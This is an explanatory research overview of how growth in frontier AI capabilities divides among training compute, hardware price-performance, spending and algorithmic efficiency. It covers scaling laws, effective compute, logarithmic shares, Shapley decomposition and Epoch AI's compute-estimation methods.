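# What Drives the Growth of Frontier AI Capabilities: Estimating the Shares of Compute, Hardware, Algorithms, Data and AI-Assisted Research

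## What it means to split AI progress into its drivers

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, and each year's models can do more than the previous year's. This progress has several drivers. Developers spend more on computing for each model, and the chips they buy perform more calculations per dollar. Researchers find better ways to train models and better data to train them on. AI systems have also recently begun to do part of this research. Economists, AI companies and independent research groups have tried to work out how much of each year's progress comes from each driver.

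The split matters for forecasting because the drivers have different limits. Money, chips and electricity can run short, but a better training method works for anyone who learns it, including competitors with much smaller budgets. If spending explains most of the progress, progress should slow when investment does. If better methods explain most of it, capabilities could keep rising for longer and spread faster.

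Nearly all the estimates rest on the same bookkeeping, which converts everything, good ideas included, into amounts of computing.

### Training compute and scaling laws

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers often don't disclose this number, so outsiders estimate it. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) describes two ways to do so.

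One way to estimate training compute is to count the model's operations. A language model has N parameters, the values adjusted during training, and is trained on D tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to run the network forward and about four more to work backward and calculate how to adjust the parameters. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × N × D. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

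The other way to estimate training compute is from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the training time, each chip's peak speed, and the fraction of that peak the chips achieve. A common guess for that fraction is 30%. Ten thousand chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running for 100 days at 30%, perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) judges that the largest training runs have now probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP.

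More compute gives better models in a fairly regular way. A scaling law is a fitted formula for that regularity. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, start from a well-known one for transformers, the kind of neural network behind most current language models:

L = L₀ + a / N^α + b / D^β

Here L is the model's error in predicting text. L₀ is the error that any model would have, since text is never fully predictable. The next term is the error from having too few parameters, and the last is the error from having too little data. The constants a, b, α and β come from fitting the formula to real training runs. Because N and D enter as powers, each tenfold increase in parameters cuts the parameter term by the same fraction, whether the model starts out small or large. This is why researchers nearly always plot compute on a logarithmic scale, where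 equal distances stand for equal multiples.

### Two yardsticks for capability

The L in that formula, prediction error on a fixed body of text, is one of the two usual measures of AI progress. It changes smoothly, and researchers have reported it on the same few collections of text for many years, so Ho and colleagues could compare models from 2012 with models from 2023. But few people want a model for its ability to predict the next word of a Wikipedia article. Prediction error also misses much of the effect of post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or to reason before it answers.

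Benchmark scores are closer to what users care about. A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks, such as GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. But every benchmark has a minimum and a maximum score, so it can no longer distinguish the best models once they get nearly everything right. Test questions also leak into training data, which inflates scores, and most developers do not disclose how often this happens, according to Bengio and colleagues. Researchers combine many benchmarks into one scale, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, to compare models over longer periods.

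### Software progress as a shift of the curve

On a graph with training compute along the bottom, on a logarithmic scale, and capability up the side, models that share one set of methods lie along a rising line. A better architecture, or a better way to filter the training text, lowers the compute needed for every level of capability, which moves the line to the left. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, uses this picture in an essay on software progress, meaning any fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. The fall can come from better data as well as better algorithms, although many papers call all of it "algorithmic progress". OpenAI used much the same definition in earlier work, when it charted the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012.

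The size of the shift is called the compute-equivalent gain. If an innovation halves the compute needed to reach a given level of error, its compute-equivalent gain is 2, because a developer without it would need twice the compute to match it. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer's gain over earlier architectures is about 7×, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.3× to 46×.

One can measure the same shift as the yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed capability, or as the rise in capability from a fixed amount of compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates both. The two changes can occur together, as with GPT-5, which probably took less compute to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, and beats it on a range of benchmarks.

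The estimated rate of software progress depends on which level of capability one holds fixed. On ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the compute needed for 60% accuracy halves about every eight months. For 88% accuracy, close to the best results of the time, they estimate that it halves in less than a month. An old method may need almost unlimited compute to reach a score that a new one reaches easily, so a hard target makes progress look much faster. Anyone quoting a rate of software progress should say what the target was.

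### Effective compute

Once an improvement in method has a size in units of compute, it can go into the same product as money and chips. Dollars spent, times operations per dollar, gives the physical number of operations. Multiplying by the efficiency gained since some reference date gives effective compute:

effective compute = spending × price-performance × efficiency

Price-performance here means computing operations per dollar of hardware. Epoch AI's *direct approach interactive model*, a forecasting tool, estimates "physical FLOP" from investment and hardware, then converts it to "effective FLOP", the amount of computing that methods from the reference date would have needed to perform equally well. If methods have become three times as efficient since that date, a training run of 10²⁵ physical FLOP counts as 3 × 10²⁵ effective FLOP.

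Efficiency is the inverse of the compute required to reach a given level of performance. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-2, a language model from 2019, as an example. The compute needed to train a model to GPT-2's prediction error fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so efficiency on that measure rose 700-fold, or about 2.5× a year.

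Multiplying by a single efficiency figure is valid only if the figure is the same for small and large training runs, which would make the old and new lines on the graph parallel. Researchers dispute this assumption.

The factors multiply because each acts on the result of the others. If a developer spends 2.5 times as much, and each dollar buys 1.5 times as many operations, the developer gets 3.75 times as many operations. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

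log(effective compute) = log(spending) + log(price-performance) + log(efficiency)

Growth rates therefore add when measured as changes in the logarithm. The same rule applies within the efficiency term. Ho and colleagues treat better methods as if they enlarged both the model and its dataset, and they add the two growth rates because compute is proportional to N × D. If better methods double the effective number of parameters every 24 months and the effective amount of data every 12, effective compute doubles every 8 months, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

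### Turning growth rates into shares

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) estimate in *From AGI to ASI* that each year hardware gives 1.5 times as much compute per dollar, investment in hardware grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Multiplying these gives 11.25, which they round down to 10 to be cautious.

What share of the growth belongs to each? Ordinary percentages are no help. The three increases are 50%, 150% and 200%, which sum to 400%, while effective compute has risen by 1,025%. The missing part comes from the factors acting on one another, and it belongs to none of them in particular. Logarithms leave no such remainder:

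| Driver | Growth per year | Natural logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware price-performance | 1.5× | 0.405 | 17% |
| Investment | 2.5× | 0.916 | 38% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3× | 1.099 | 45% |
| Together | 11.25× | 2.420 | 100% |

Physical compute, which is hardware and investment together, accounts for 55%. The same arithmetic works over longer periods. Ho and colleagues extrapolate a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2014 and 2023, against roughly a million-fold growth in physical compute. In logarithms, efficiency makes up about 42% of the total, even though its multiple is much smaller.

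Log shares also change less than the growth rates behind them. Genewein and colleagues cite a higher estimate of efficiency growth, 6× a year instead of 3×. Using it doubles the growth of effective compute to 22.5× a year, but raises the algorithmic share only from 45% to 58%. Two people can therefore agree that the split is roughly half and half and still expect very different amounts of progress.

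The table has no separate rows for data or AI-assisted research. Data quantity counts toward physical compute, since more tokens take more operations, and data quality counts toward efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues model AI-assisted research as making efficiency grow faster, so the 3× already includes whatever it has contributed so far.

The shares also don't show what would happen if one driver stopped. Efficiency might not have tripled if spending had stood still, because researchers find better methods by running experiments, and experiments need compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker model this dependence in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). They measure capability by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. In their model, time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by efficiency, and efficiency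 depends on experimental compute. Combined with their assumptions about past trends, this makes the growth rate of time horizon proportional to the growth rate of compute. If they are right, a slowdown in spending would also slow efficiency gains, and a 45% share for algorithms would do little to keep progress going.

### Efficiency as what is left over

Researchers can track spending and chips through prices and shipments. There are usually no such records for efficiency, so most researchers infer it by measuring the total improvement, subtracting what extra compute should have produced, and attributing the rest to efficiency. Economists have long treated productivity this way. They take the growth of output, subtract the part that extra labour and capital explain, and attribute the remainder, called the Solow residual after the economist Robert Solow, to technology.

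Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, does this subtraction using the time people take to complete their work. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks after being randomly assigned one of 13 language models or none. For each later year of model release, the logarithm of the time taken fell by 0.083, so tasks took roughly 8% less time. Merali estimated that a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a fall of about 0.061 in the same logarithm. Compute grew about sixfold a year among these models, so it accounts for 0.048 of the yearly fall. Merali calls the remaining 0.035 "the Solow residual of AI production". By these figures, compute explains 58% of the improvement and everything else explains 42%, though the abstract gives 56% and 44%.

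The split is much less certain than the total. The compute estimate has a p-value of about 0.31, meaning that if compute had no effect, chance alone would produce an association at least this strong about three times in ten. If the effect of compute were half as large, which is easily consistent with the data, the residual would grow from 42% of the total to 71%. Merali's method is also likely to overstate the effect of compute, and so understate the residual, because it estimates the two slopes in separate regressions. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the compute slope probably includes some of the effect of better methods.

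Overestimating the measured part of growth makes the residual too small, and underestimating it makes the residual too large. Suppose a rise in benchmark scores implies that effective compute grew 11.25-fold in a year. An analyst who believes physical compute grew 3.75-fold will conclude that efficiency tripled. If physical compute really grew 5-fold, the rate Bengio and colleagues give for the most compute-intensive models, the same algorithms improved efficiency only 2.25-fold.

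The residual also combines effects that would ideally be measured separately. Merali's residual includes gains from users learning to work with AI. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate better data from algorithms that make better use of the same data. Training aimed at a particular benchmark raises scores on it without extra compute, so this also looks like an efficiency gain.

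### Shapley decomposition

Log shares divide up the growth of effective compute. They divide up the growth of capability equally well only if capability rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. It often does not, if only because no model can score above 100%. When the relationship is not linear, the gain from a better method depends on how much compute the developer already has, and each driver's share of the credit depends on which change one counts first.

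Suppose a model scores 40 on a test. With a larger training run and the old methods, it would score 55. With better methods and the old amount of compute, it would score 50. With both, it would score 70.

| Order of the changes | Credit to compute | Credit to methods |
|---|---|---|
| Compute first, then methods | 15 | 15 |
| Methods first, then compute | 20 | 10 |
| Average | 17.5 | 12.5 |

Neither order is more correct. Shapley decomposition, a technique from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it, averages each cause's contribution over all possible orders. This gives compute 17.5 of the 30 points, or 58%, and methods 12.5, or 42%. With three causes there are six orders. Erdil and Besiroglu used the technique to divide progress in image classification among compute, data and algorithms, and Ho and colleagues later applied it to language models. It is attractive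 because the contributions always sum to the whole and causes with identical effects get identical credit.

However, averaging cannot make up for missing observations. In the example, only the scores of 40 and 70 belong to models that exist. The 55 and the 50 are guesses about models that nobody trained, and in practice such guesses come from a fitted formula much like the scaling law above. Historical data seldom help with them. As Epoch AI points out, the data do not show how GPT-4 would have performed with ten times the compute and the techniques of its day. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that their formula may fail far from the models they fitted it to, and a very large training run with decade-old methods would be very far from those models.

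## Training compute: spending, chips and hardware generations

Training compute is the easiest of the drivers to measure, because it is the product of four physical quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × training time

Utilisation, the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve, stays well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Few developers of frontier models publish all four numbers.

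### How Epoch AI fills in the missing numbers

Epoch AI keeps a public database of more than 3,700 models. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how its staff fill the gaps in that database, works through the example of ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI reported that one version, iGPT-L, took about 2,500 V100-days, the work of 2,500 Nvidia V100 chips in one day. It did not report the number format, meaning how many bits the chips used to store each number, and a chip's peak speed depends on this. Epoch assumed 16-bit numbers, which give a V100 a peak of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and a utilisation of 30%. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the estimate is:

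2,500 × 86,400 × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

The guess about utilisation adds little error, since large training runs usually achieve between 30% and 50%. The number format can matter more. The developers of MedBERT, a medical language model, reported a week of training on a single V100 but not the format, which leaves the total compute uncertain by a factor of about four. When a developer doesn't name the chip, Epoch assumes the one the company probably used that year. It may have to estimate the number of chips and the training time from press reports or similar training runs alone.

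When possible, Epoch instead calculates the number of operations as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, because this doesn't require guessing utilisation. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters on each token, so N includes only the active ones.

When a developer discloses too little for either method, Epoch estimates the model's training compute from its benchmark scores, using curves fitted to models whose compute is known. This assumes that the model is about as efficient as the others. If it is unusually efficient, the estimate will be too high, and the data will show extra compute instead of greater efficiency. Epoch therefore tells researchers to leave such estimates out of any analysis of how benchmark scores depend on compute.

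### How fast frontier training runs have grown

The common estimate that training compute grows 4× to 5× a year comes from Epoch AI's analysis of models released up to May 2024. Epoch counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. The compute used to train these models grew 5.3× a year from 2010, but growth slowed around 2018 to about 4.2× a year (90% confidence interval 3.6× to 4.9×).

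The exact rate depends on debatable choices about which models to include. The 4.2× figure leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems that used most of their compute to simulate games. Including them raises the starting point and cuts the recent rate to 3.3×. Training compute for language models as a group grew much faster, at 9.5× a year from 2017, because they started small and were catching up with the largest models in other fields. Once they had caught up, around 2020, growth for the largest ones slowed to about 5× a year.

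Extrapolating from GPT-3 gives a rough check on the growth rate. OpenAI released GPT-3 in May 2020 and trained it with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. If training compute had grown 4× a year from then, the largest model in March 2023 would have used 10²⁵ FLOP. At 5× a year, it would have used 3 × 10²⁵. GPT-4 came out that month, and Epoch AI estimates that its training used 2 × 10²⁵. The largest training run Epoch AI lists used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the compute used in the largest training run grew about 4.3× a year.

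Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges that data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025, so using 4× to 5× as the current growth rate is partly extrapolation.

### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Epoch AI fitted a separate exponential trend to each part of the hardware identity, using data on 63 frontier models released since 2018. Each part's share of the growth is calculated with the logarithmic method from the previous section.

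| Source of growth | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | 1.50× to 1.91× | 40% |
| Longer training runs | 1.53× | 1.37× to 1.71× | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 1.36× to 1.48× | 27% |

The three rates multiply to about 3.6× a year, less than the 4.17× that Epoch finds by fitting a trend directly to training compute. The figures differ because different models are missing different data. For models with all three numbers, the product grew 4.27× a year. The shares depend somewhat on how the frontier is defined. If it is the five largest models at any time instead of the ten largest, the increase in the number of chips accounts for 48% of the growth.

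Longer runs are the source of growth most likely to stop. Epoch AI estimates that training time has grown about 1.4× a year since 2020, and argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense because a developer who waits can start with better chips and methods. On current trends, frontier runs would reach nine months around 2027. If training time then stopped growing and the other two trends continued, training compute would grow about 2.4× a year, though developers could compensate by buying chips faster.

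Faster chips cost money, just as more chips and longer runs do, because each new generation has a higher price. This split therefore does not separate money from technology. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) add up the costs of hardware, energy, cloud rental and staff, spreading the price of the chips over their useful life. They find that the cost of the largest training runs has grown 2.4× a year since 2016 (95% confidence interval 2.0× to 3.1×).

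If training compute grows 4.17× a year and its cost grows 2.4×, each dollar buys about 1.7× as much compute as the year before, and spending accounts for 61% of the growth in compute on a log scale. That improvement is faster than Epoch's long-run figure for chips, roughly 30% a year. If cost instead grows 3.1× a year, the top of its interval, compute per dollar improves by only about 1.35× a year, which is close to Epoch's figure, and spending accounts for 79%. Spending therefore probably explains more than half of the growth in training compute, but its share is uncertain by some 30 percentage points.

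### What one generation of chips adds

Chip speeds have risen partly because engineers fit more and better circuits on each chip, and partly because chips now do less precise arithmetic. A 16-bit number takes half the memory and circuitry of a 32-bit one, and as a rule of thumb, halving the number of bits doubles the speed. Since 2017, Nvidia's AI chips have also had tensor cores, circuits that multiply blocks of numbers at once. The speeds below are in trillions of operations a second and come from Epoch AI's hardware data.

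| Nvidia chip | Year | 32-bit, no tensor cores | 16-bit, tensor cores | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 16 | 125 | none listed |
| A100 | 2020 | 19 | 310 | 620 |
| H100 | 2022 | 67 | 990 | 2,000 |
| B200 | 2024 | 62 | 2,200 | 4,500 |

Nvidia focused its improvements on the 16-bit arithmetic that AI developers use. Each generation of its chips is between two and a bit over three times as fast as the one before at 16 bits, but the B200 is slightly slower than the H100 at 32 bits.

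With the number format fixed at 16 bits, chip speed grew 36% a year, according to Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (2024). With changes of format included, speed per chip has grown about 60% a year since 2015, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). The difference between these rates implies that new formats and tensor cores account for about a third of the growth. In Epoch's hardware data, they account for about half of the growth since they were introduced.

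The growth from shrinking number formats is running out. Common formats have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI judges that there is little or no room to go further. But Epoch AI also found that past formats took three to four years to come into wide use, so some of the gain from the newest ones may still be to come.

Lower precision also makes it harder to separate hardware gains from algorithmic ones. Epoch counts an 8-bit operation as one FLOP, just like a 16-bit one, so switching from 16 to 8 bits can double a training run's recorded compute without new chips. But researchers first had to learn how to train well at lower precision, and that could fairly count as algorithmic progress. If an 8-bit operation contributes slightly less to training than a 16-bit one, counting them equally also overstates the growth of compute and understates the growth of efficiency.

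Speed per dollar rises more slowly than speed per chip. Nvidia's flagship chip cost $5,700 in 2016 (the P100) and $34,000 in 2022 (the H100), a sixfold increase, while computation per dollar rose seventeenfold. Nearly all of that gain depended on the new formats. At 32 bits without tensor cores, the H100 is six or seven times as fast as the P100, so computation per dollar by that measure barely rose in six years.

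Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar grew 49% a year after inflation for the chips companies bought between 2023 and 2025 (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%). It rose only about 6% a year until mid-2024, while most of the money went to H100s, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell. The estimate covers only twelve quarters and one change of generation, which is a weak basis for a long-run rate. The older figure of about 30% a year covers several generations.

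A developer with $2.6 billion for chips could buy 100,000 H100s at the 2025 price of $26,000 each. Running for 100 days at 40% utilisation, they would perform about 3.4 × 10²⁶ operations. The GB200, a Blackwell chip, is 2.5 times as fast as an H100 at 16 bits but gives only 1.76 times the performance per dollar. The same money buys about 70,000 GB200s, which would perform about 6 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days at the same utilisation. Frontier training compute grows 4× to 5× a year, or 16- to 25-fold in the roughly two years between chip generations. A new generation supplies only a small part of that increase unless the developer also spends much more.

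Epoch rates the later GB300 at 2.33 times the H100's performance per dollar. It lists the same 16-bit speed for the GB300 and the GB200, so the extra performance probably comes from 4-bit arithmetic. Training would then benefit only where 4-bit numbers are precise enough.

Price-performance also depends on whether the buyer pays a chip designer's profit margin. By Epoch's figures, Google's TPU v6e delivers 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, but Google pays only what its manufacturing partners charge, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's margin. A developer that switches to chips of its own design can therefore get more compute for its money without any advance in technology.

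### Why industry totals grow at different rates

Industry-wide figures measure chip sales or total computing capacity rather than training compute, though they are often used as a proxy for its growth. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. It grew about 6× in 2023, when the H100 arrived and demand surged after ChatGPT. The total stock of AI computing capacity, which also includes chips sold earlier, has grown about 3.3× a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI.

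Capacity is measured in operations per second, whereas training compute is the total number of operations used in training. A developer that trains for twice as long on the same chips doubles its training compute, but its capacity stays the same.

Epoch estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab) together used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. The rest went to smaller developers, open models, and uses such as recommending videos and advertisements.

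A frontier lab uses only part of its compute to train its next model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, about 17 times as much as two years earlier. In 2025, OpenAI used roughly half of its compute to serve users and half for research and training. In 2024, most of its research and training compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. At 40% utilisation, 1.7 million H100s could perform about 2 × 10²⁸ operations in a year, about 40 times the compute used to train Grok 4. OpenAI could therefore train much larger models without new chips. It could also train a smaller model while adding chips, as it probably did with GPT-5.

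Spending is an even less direct measure of training compute. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* listed estimates that spending on compute was growing 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× a year at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If computation became cheaper, Anthropic's compute would grow faster than its spending. But both companies rent most of their chips, and rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026, so a dollar may have bought less computation than the trend in chip prices suggests.

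In the same listing, the capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6× in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6×. An agent produces its output one token at a time, and the chip often has to wait for data from memory or other chips. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index accounts for arithmetic speed, memory and communication, and newer chips have improved a great deal on the last two. Utilisation is the only term in the hardware identity that captures these improvements. Some of the gain probably reaches training too, because reinforcement learning requires generating very large numbers of answers.

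The difference in growth rates also limits how long the leading labs can keep expanding this fast. OpenAI's computing power has grown about 4× a year, while the world's total has grown about 3×. Epoch works through a case in which the top two labs start with 20% of the world's compute and these rates continue. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world's total. For the labs to keep growing 4× a year, the world would then have to more than double its spending on AI hardware and data centres every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

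### Errors in compute become errors in efficiency

Epoch AI gives each model in its database a confidence label that corresponds to a 90% interval. "Confident" means the true figure is probably within a factor of 3 of the estimate, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31. GPT-4 is labeled Speculative because the estimate relies on second-hand reports about its training time and hardware. Taken literally, the interval for GPT-4's training compute runs from about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, twice the compute of GPT-3, to 6 × 10²⁶, more than Grok 4. But the label reflects the least certain of a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size, so the compute estimate may be more precise than this interval suggests.

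Researchers usually infer efficiency as a residual, so underestimating compute by this much overestimates efficiency by the same factor, and vice versa. Suppose benchmark scores imply that effective compute grew 100-fold between two models released two years apart. An analyst who believes physical compute grew 16-fold will conclude that efficiency rose 6.25-fold, or 2.5× a year. If the newer model really used three times as much compute as the analyst thinks, efficiency rose only 1.4× a year. If it used a third as much, efficiency rose 4.3× a year. All three rates are possible for a model with Epoch's best confidence label.

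The table gives the factor by which an estimated yearly rate of efficiency gain would be wrong if the analyst compared only two models and misjudged the compute of one. This error shrinks as the models get further apart in time, because the effect of the misjudgment is spread over more years.

| Error in one model's compute | Models 2 years apart | 5 years apart | 10 years apart |
|---|---|---|---|
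| 3× | 1.7× | 1.2× | 1.1× |
| 10× | 3.2× | 1.6× | 1.3× |
| 31× | 5.6× | 2.0× | 1.4× |

With many models, random errors partly cancel. An error that is the same for every model shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope, but errors that grow over time bias the slope. Among the 22 frontier models with utilisation figures, Epoch AI found a slight upward trend in utilisation of 1.1× a year (90% confidence interval 1.0× to 1.2×). Better low-level code, some of it now written by AI, could help this trend continue. An analyst who assumes 30% utilisation for every year would miss that growth in compute and attribute an extra 10% a year to efficiency. Secrecy makes utilisation harder to check for the newest closed models, which most influence estimates of the current growth rate.

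## Estimating efficiency from the record of older models, 2012 to 2023

Researchers who know how much compute went into old and new models can estimate how much less the newer methods need for the same result. Three studies did this for models released between 2012 and 2023, two for image classifiers and one for language models, and their estimates became the standard figures for efficiency gains. Several forecasts of how fast AI could accelerate still rely on the figure for language models, roughly 3× a year, although the evidence for it is weak.

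### Matching AlexNet with less compute

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, held capability fixed at the level of AlexNet and measured how much training compute newer designs needed to reach it. The target was the accuracy of their copy of AlexNet, which had the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of ImageNet's test images. They retrained most of the newer designs from open-source code. They calculated each design's compute by multiplying the operations per training image by the number of images in the training set and the number of passes through the set.

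By 2019, the most efficient design, EfficientNet-b0, matched AlexNet with 44 times less compute. It needed 22 times fewer passes through the training data, and each pass took half as many operations. Over those seven years, the compute required halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 1.7× a year. Moore's law, the trend of chip density doubling every two years, would have made the same training only 11 times cheaper.

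The 44× gain depends on some small choices. AlexNet reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30×. For the newer designs, Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the learning-rate schedule, which sets how much a model is adjusted at each stage of training. This change alone often raised measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

Efficiency improved faster on other tasks. In translation, the transformer matched a system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute, which means the compute needed halved every six months. In Go, AlphaZero needed an eighth of the compute of AlphaGo Zero about a year later, though both systems came from the same research group.

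Hernandez and Brown think their estimate of 44× is probably too low because it counts only gains made after AlexNet. No earlier system had reached AlexNet's accuracy, and scaling one up to do so might have taken an enormous amount of compute. They suggest that the first appearance of a capability could represent an efficiency gain of 100× or more, which their method leaves out.

Hernandez and Brown also multiplied their efficiency estimate by the growth of physical compute. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold and image classifiers became 25 times as efficient, which gives a 7.5 million-fold increase in effective compute. Efficiency accounts for 20% of that increase on a log scale. But the calculation combines the compute of the largest systems of 2018 with the efficiency of small image classifiers, and they say it is more speculative than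 the rest of their work.

### A scaling law for image models

The rate one gets from a fixed target depends heavily on the target, as Erdil and Besiroglu showed for ImageNet. They therefore fitted one formula to about a hundred image classifiers of different sizes and dates:

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = c₀ + c₁ × (year − 2012) + c₂ × log(compute)

D = d₀ + d₁ × (year − 2012) + d₂ × log(training images)

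The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Because the formula multiplies the two parts, a model with too little compute or too few images will do badly, however much it has of the other. The coefficient c₂ measures the benefit of more compute, and c₁ measures the benefit of a later date with compute unchanged, which Erdil and Besiroglu interpret as the benefit of better methods. They estimate c₁ at 0.159 and c₂ at 0.154. A year of better methods therefore had the same effect as raising the natural logarithm of compute by 0.159 / 0.154 ≈ 1.03, or using about 2.8 times as much compute.

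They then refitted the formula to many random resamples of the data. On average, the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months (95% confidence interval 4 to 25 months), equivalent to a 2.5× gain in efficiency each year. Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months lies inside that interval. Their estimate uses AlexNet's accuracy as the target, which is easy to reach and so makes progress look slower.

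Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a summary of the study, attributes about 45% of progress in image classification to compute, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more data. These round figures come from Shapley decompositions of particular pairs of models. The shares vary considerably between pairs, with algorithms mattering most in the early years and scale mattering more later. Better algorithms account for 71% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, a 2016 design trained on the same number of images. Algorithms and compute each account for 44% of the improvement from AlexNet to ViT-H/14, a large vision transformer. Algorithms account for only 30% of the improvement from ResNeXt-101 to ViT-e, a still larger transformer.

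Fitting a formula avoids having to choose a target, but *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out that this approach in effect averages over many targets, needs a lot of data, and assumes a form of scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right.

### The same method for language models

Ho and colleagues collected more than 400 language models from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. The method needs each model's prediction error, publication date, number of parameters and training set size, and they had all four for 231 models. The errors come from three standard test texts: Penn Treebank and two collections of Wikipedia articles, WikiText-103 and WikiText-2. For the main analysis they kept at most three models per paper, which removed about 50 of the 231.

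They added time to the scaling law for transformers:

L = L₀ + (a / N^α) × e^(−g × t) + (b / D^β) × e^(−h × t)

The terms in N and D are still the errors from having too few parameters and too little data, and α and β set how quickly those errors fall as N and D grow. The new symbols are t, the number of years since a reference date, and g and h, the yearly rates at which better methods shrink the two errors when N and D stay the same.

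Shrinking the parameter error by e^(−g × t) has the same effect as multiplying the number of parameters by e^(g × t / α). Better methods therefore enlarge the effective model at a rate of g/α a year and the effective dataset at a rate of h/β. Since compute is proportional to N × D, the rates add:

halving time = ln 2 / (g/α + h/β)

In the first version of the paper, the estimates were α = 0.068, β = 0.040, g = 0.004 and h = 0.036. These make the parameter part 0.06 and the data part 0.90, which together give a halving time of 8.7 months, close to the paper's median of 8.4 months from resampled data.

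The division between g and h is unreliable. Neither is significantly different from zero, and when a refit raises one it lowers the other. Only their combined effect is reasonably stable. Taken literally, these estimates mean that nearly all the progress came from better data or better use of data. For image models, Erdil and Besiroglu found that more than three quarters of the progress came from better use of compute.

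### Choosing among ninety formulas

The formula above is one of about 90 that Ho and colleagues tried. They combined 15 basic structures with several settings for regularisation, a penalty that keeps fitted constants from becoming too large. The structures differ in whether methods improve the use of parameters, data or both, and in which constants vary between test texts.

They compared the candidate formulas by leave-one-out cross-validation, in which they removed one language model from the data, fitted each formula to the rest, predicted the missing model's error, and repeated this for every model. Their preferred formula has separate values of a and b for each test text and shares all the other constants. It omits L₀, which they could not estimate reliably from the data. The formula explains about 91% of the variation in the held-out errors.

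Cross-validation gives fairly good evidence that methods improved. A formula with no yearly improvement had a mean squared prediction error of about 0.064, against 0.048 for the preferred formula. Cross-validation gives much weaker evidence about how fast methods improved, because many formulas predict almost equally well but imply different rates.

One structure that Ho and colleagues rejected used only total compute, without separating parameters from data. It gave halving times of one to five months, or efficiency gains of 5× to 4,000× a year. They had good reason to reject it, because it implies that a one-parameter model could match a trillion-parameter one given enough training data, and it predicted held-out models less well.

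The estimate also depends on how training data is counted. Ho and colleagues counted each token in the training set once, even if developers trained on it many times. When they counted every repetition, the median halving time fell from 6.1 months to 3.0, which raises the yearly gain from about 4× to 16×. When they assumed that repetitions have diminishing returns, which is more realistic, the halving time was 3.4 months in one version and 5.8 in another that filled in missing data.

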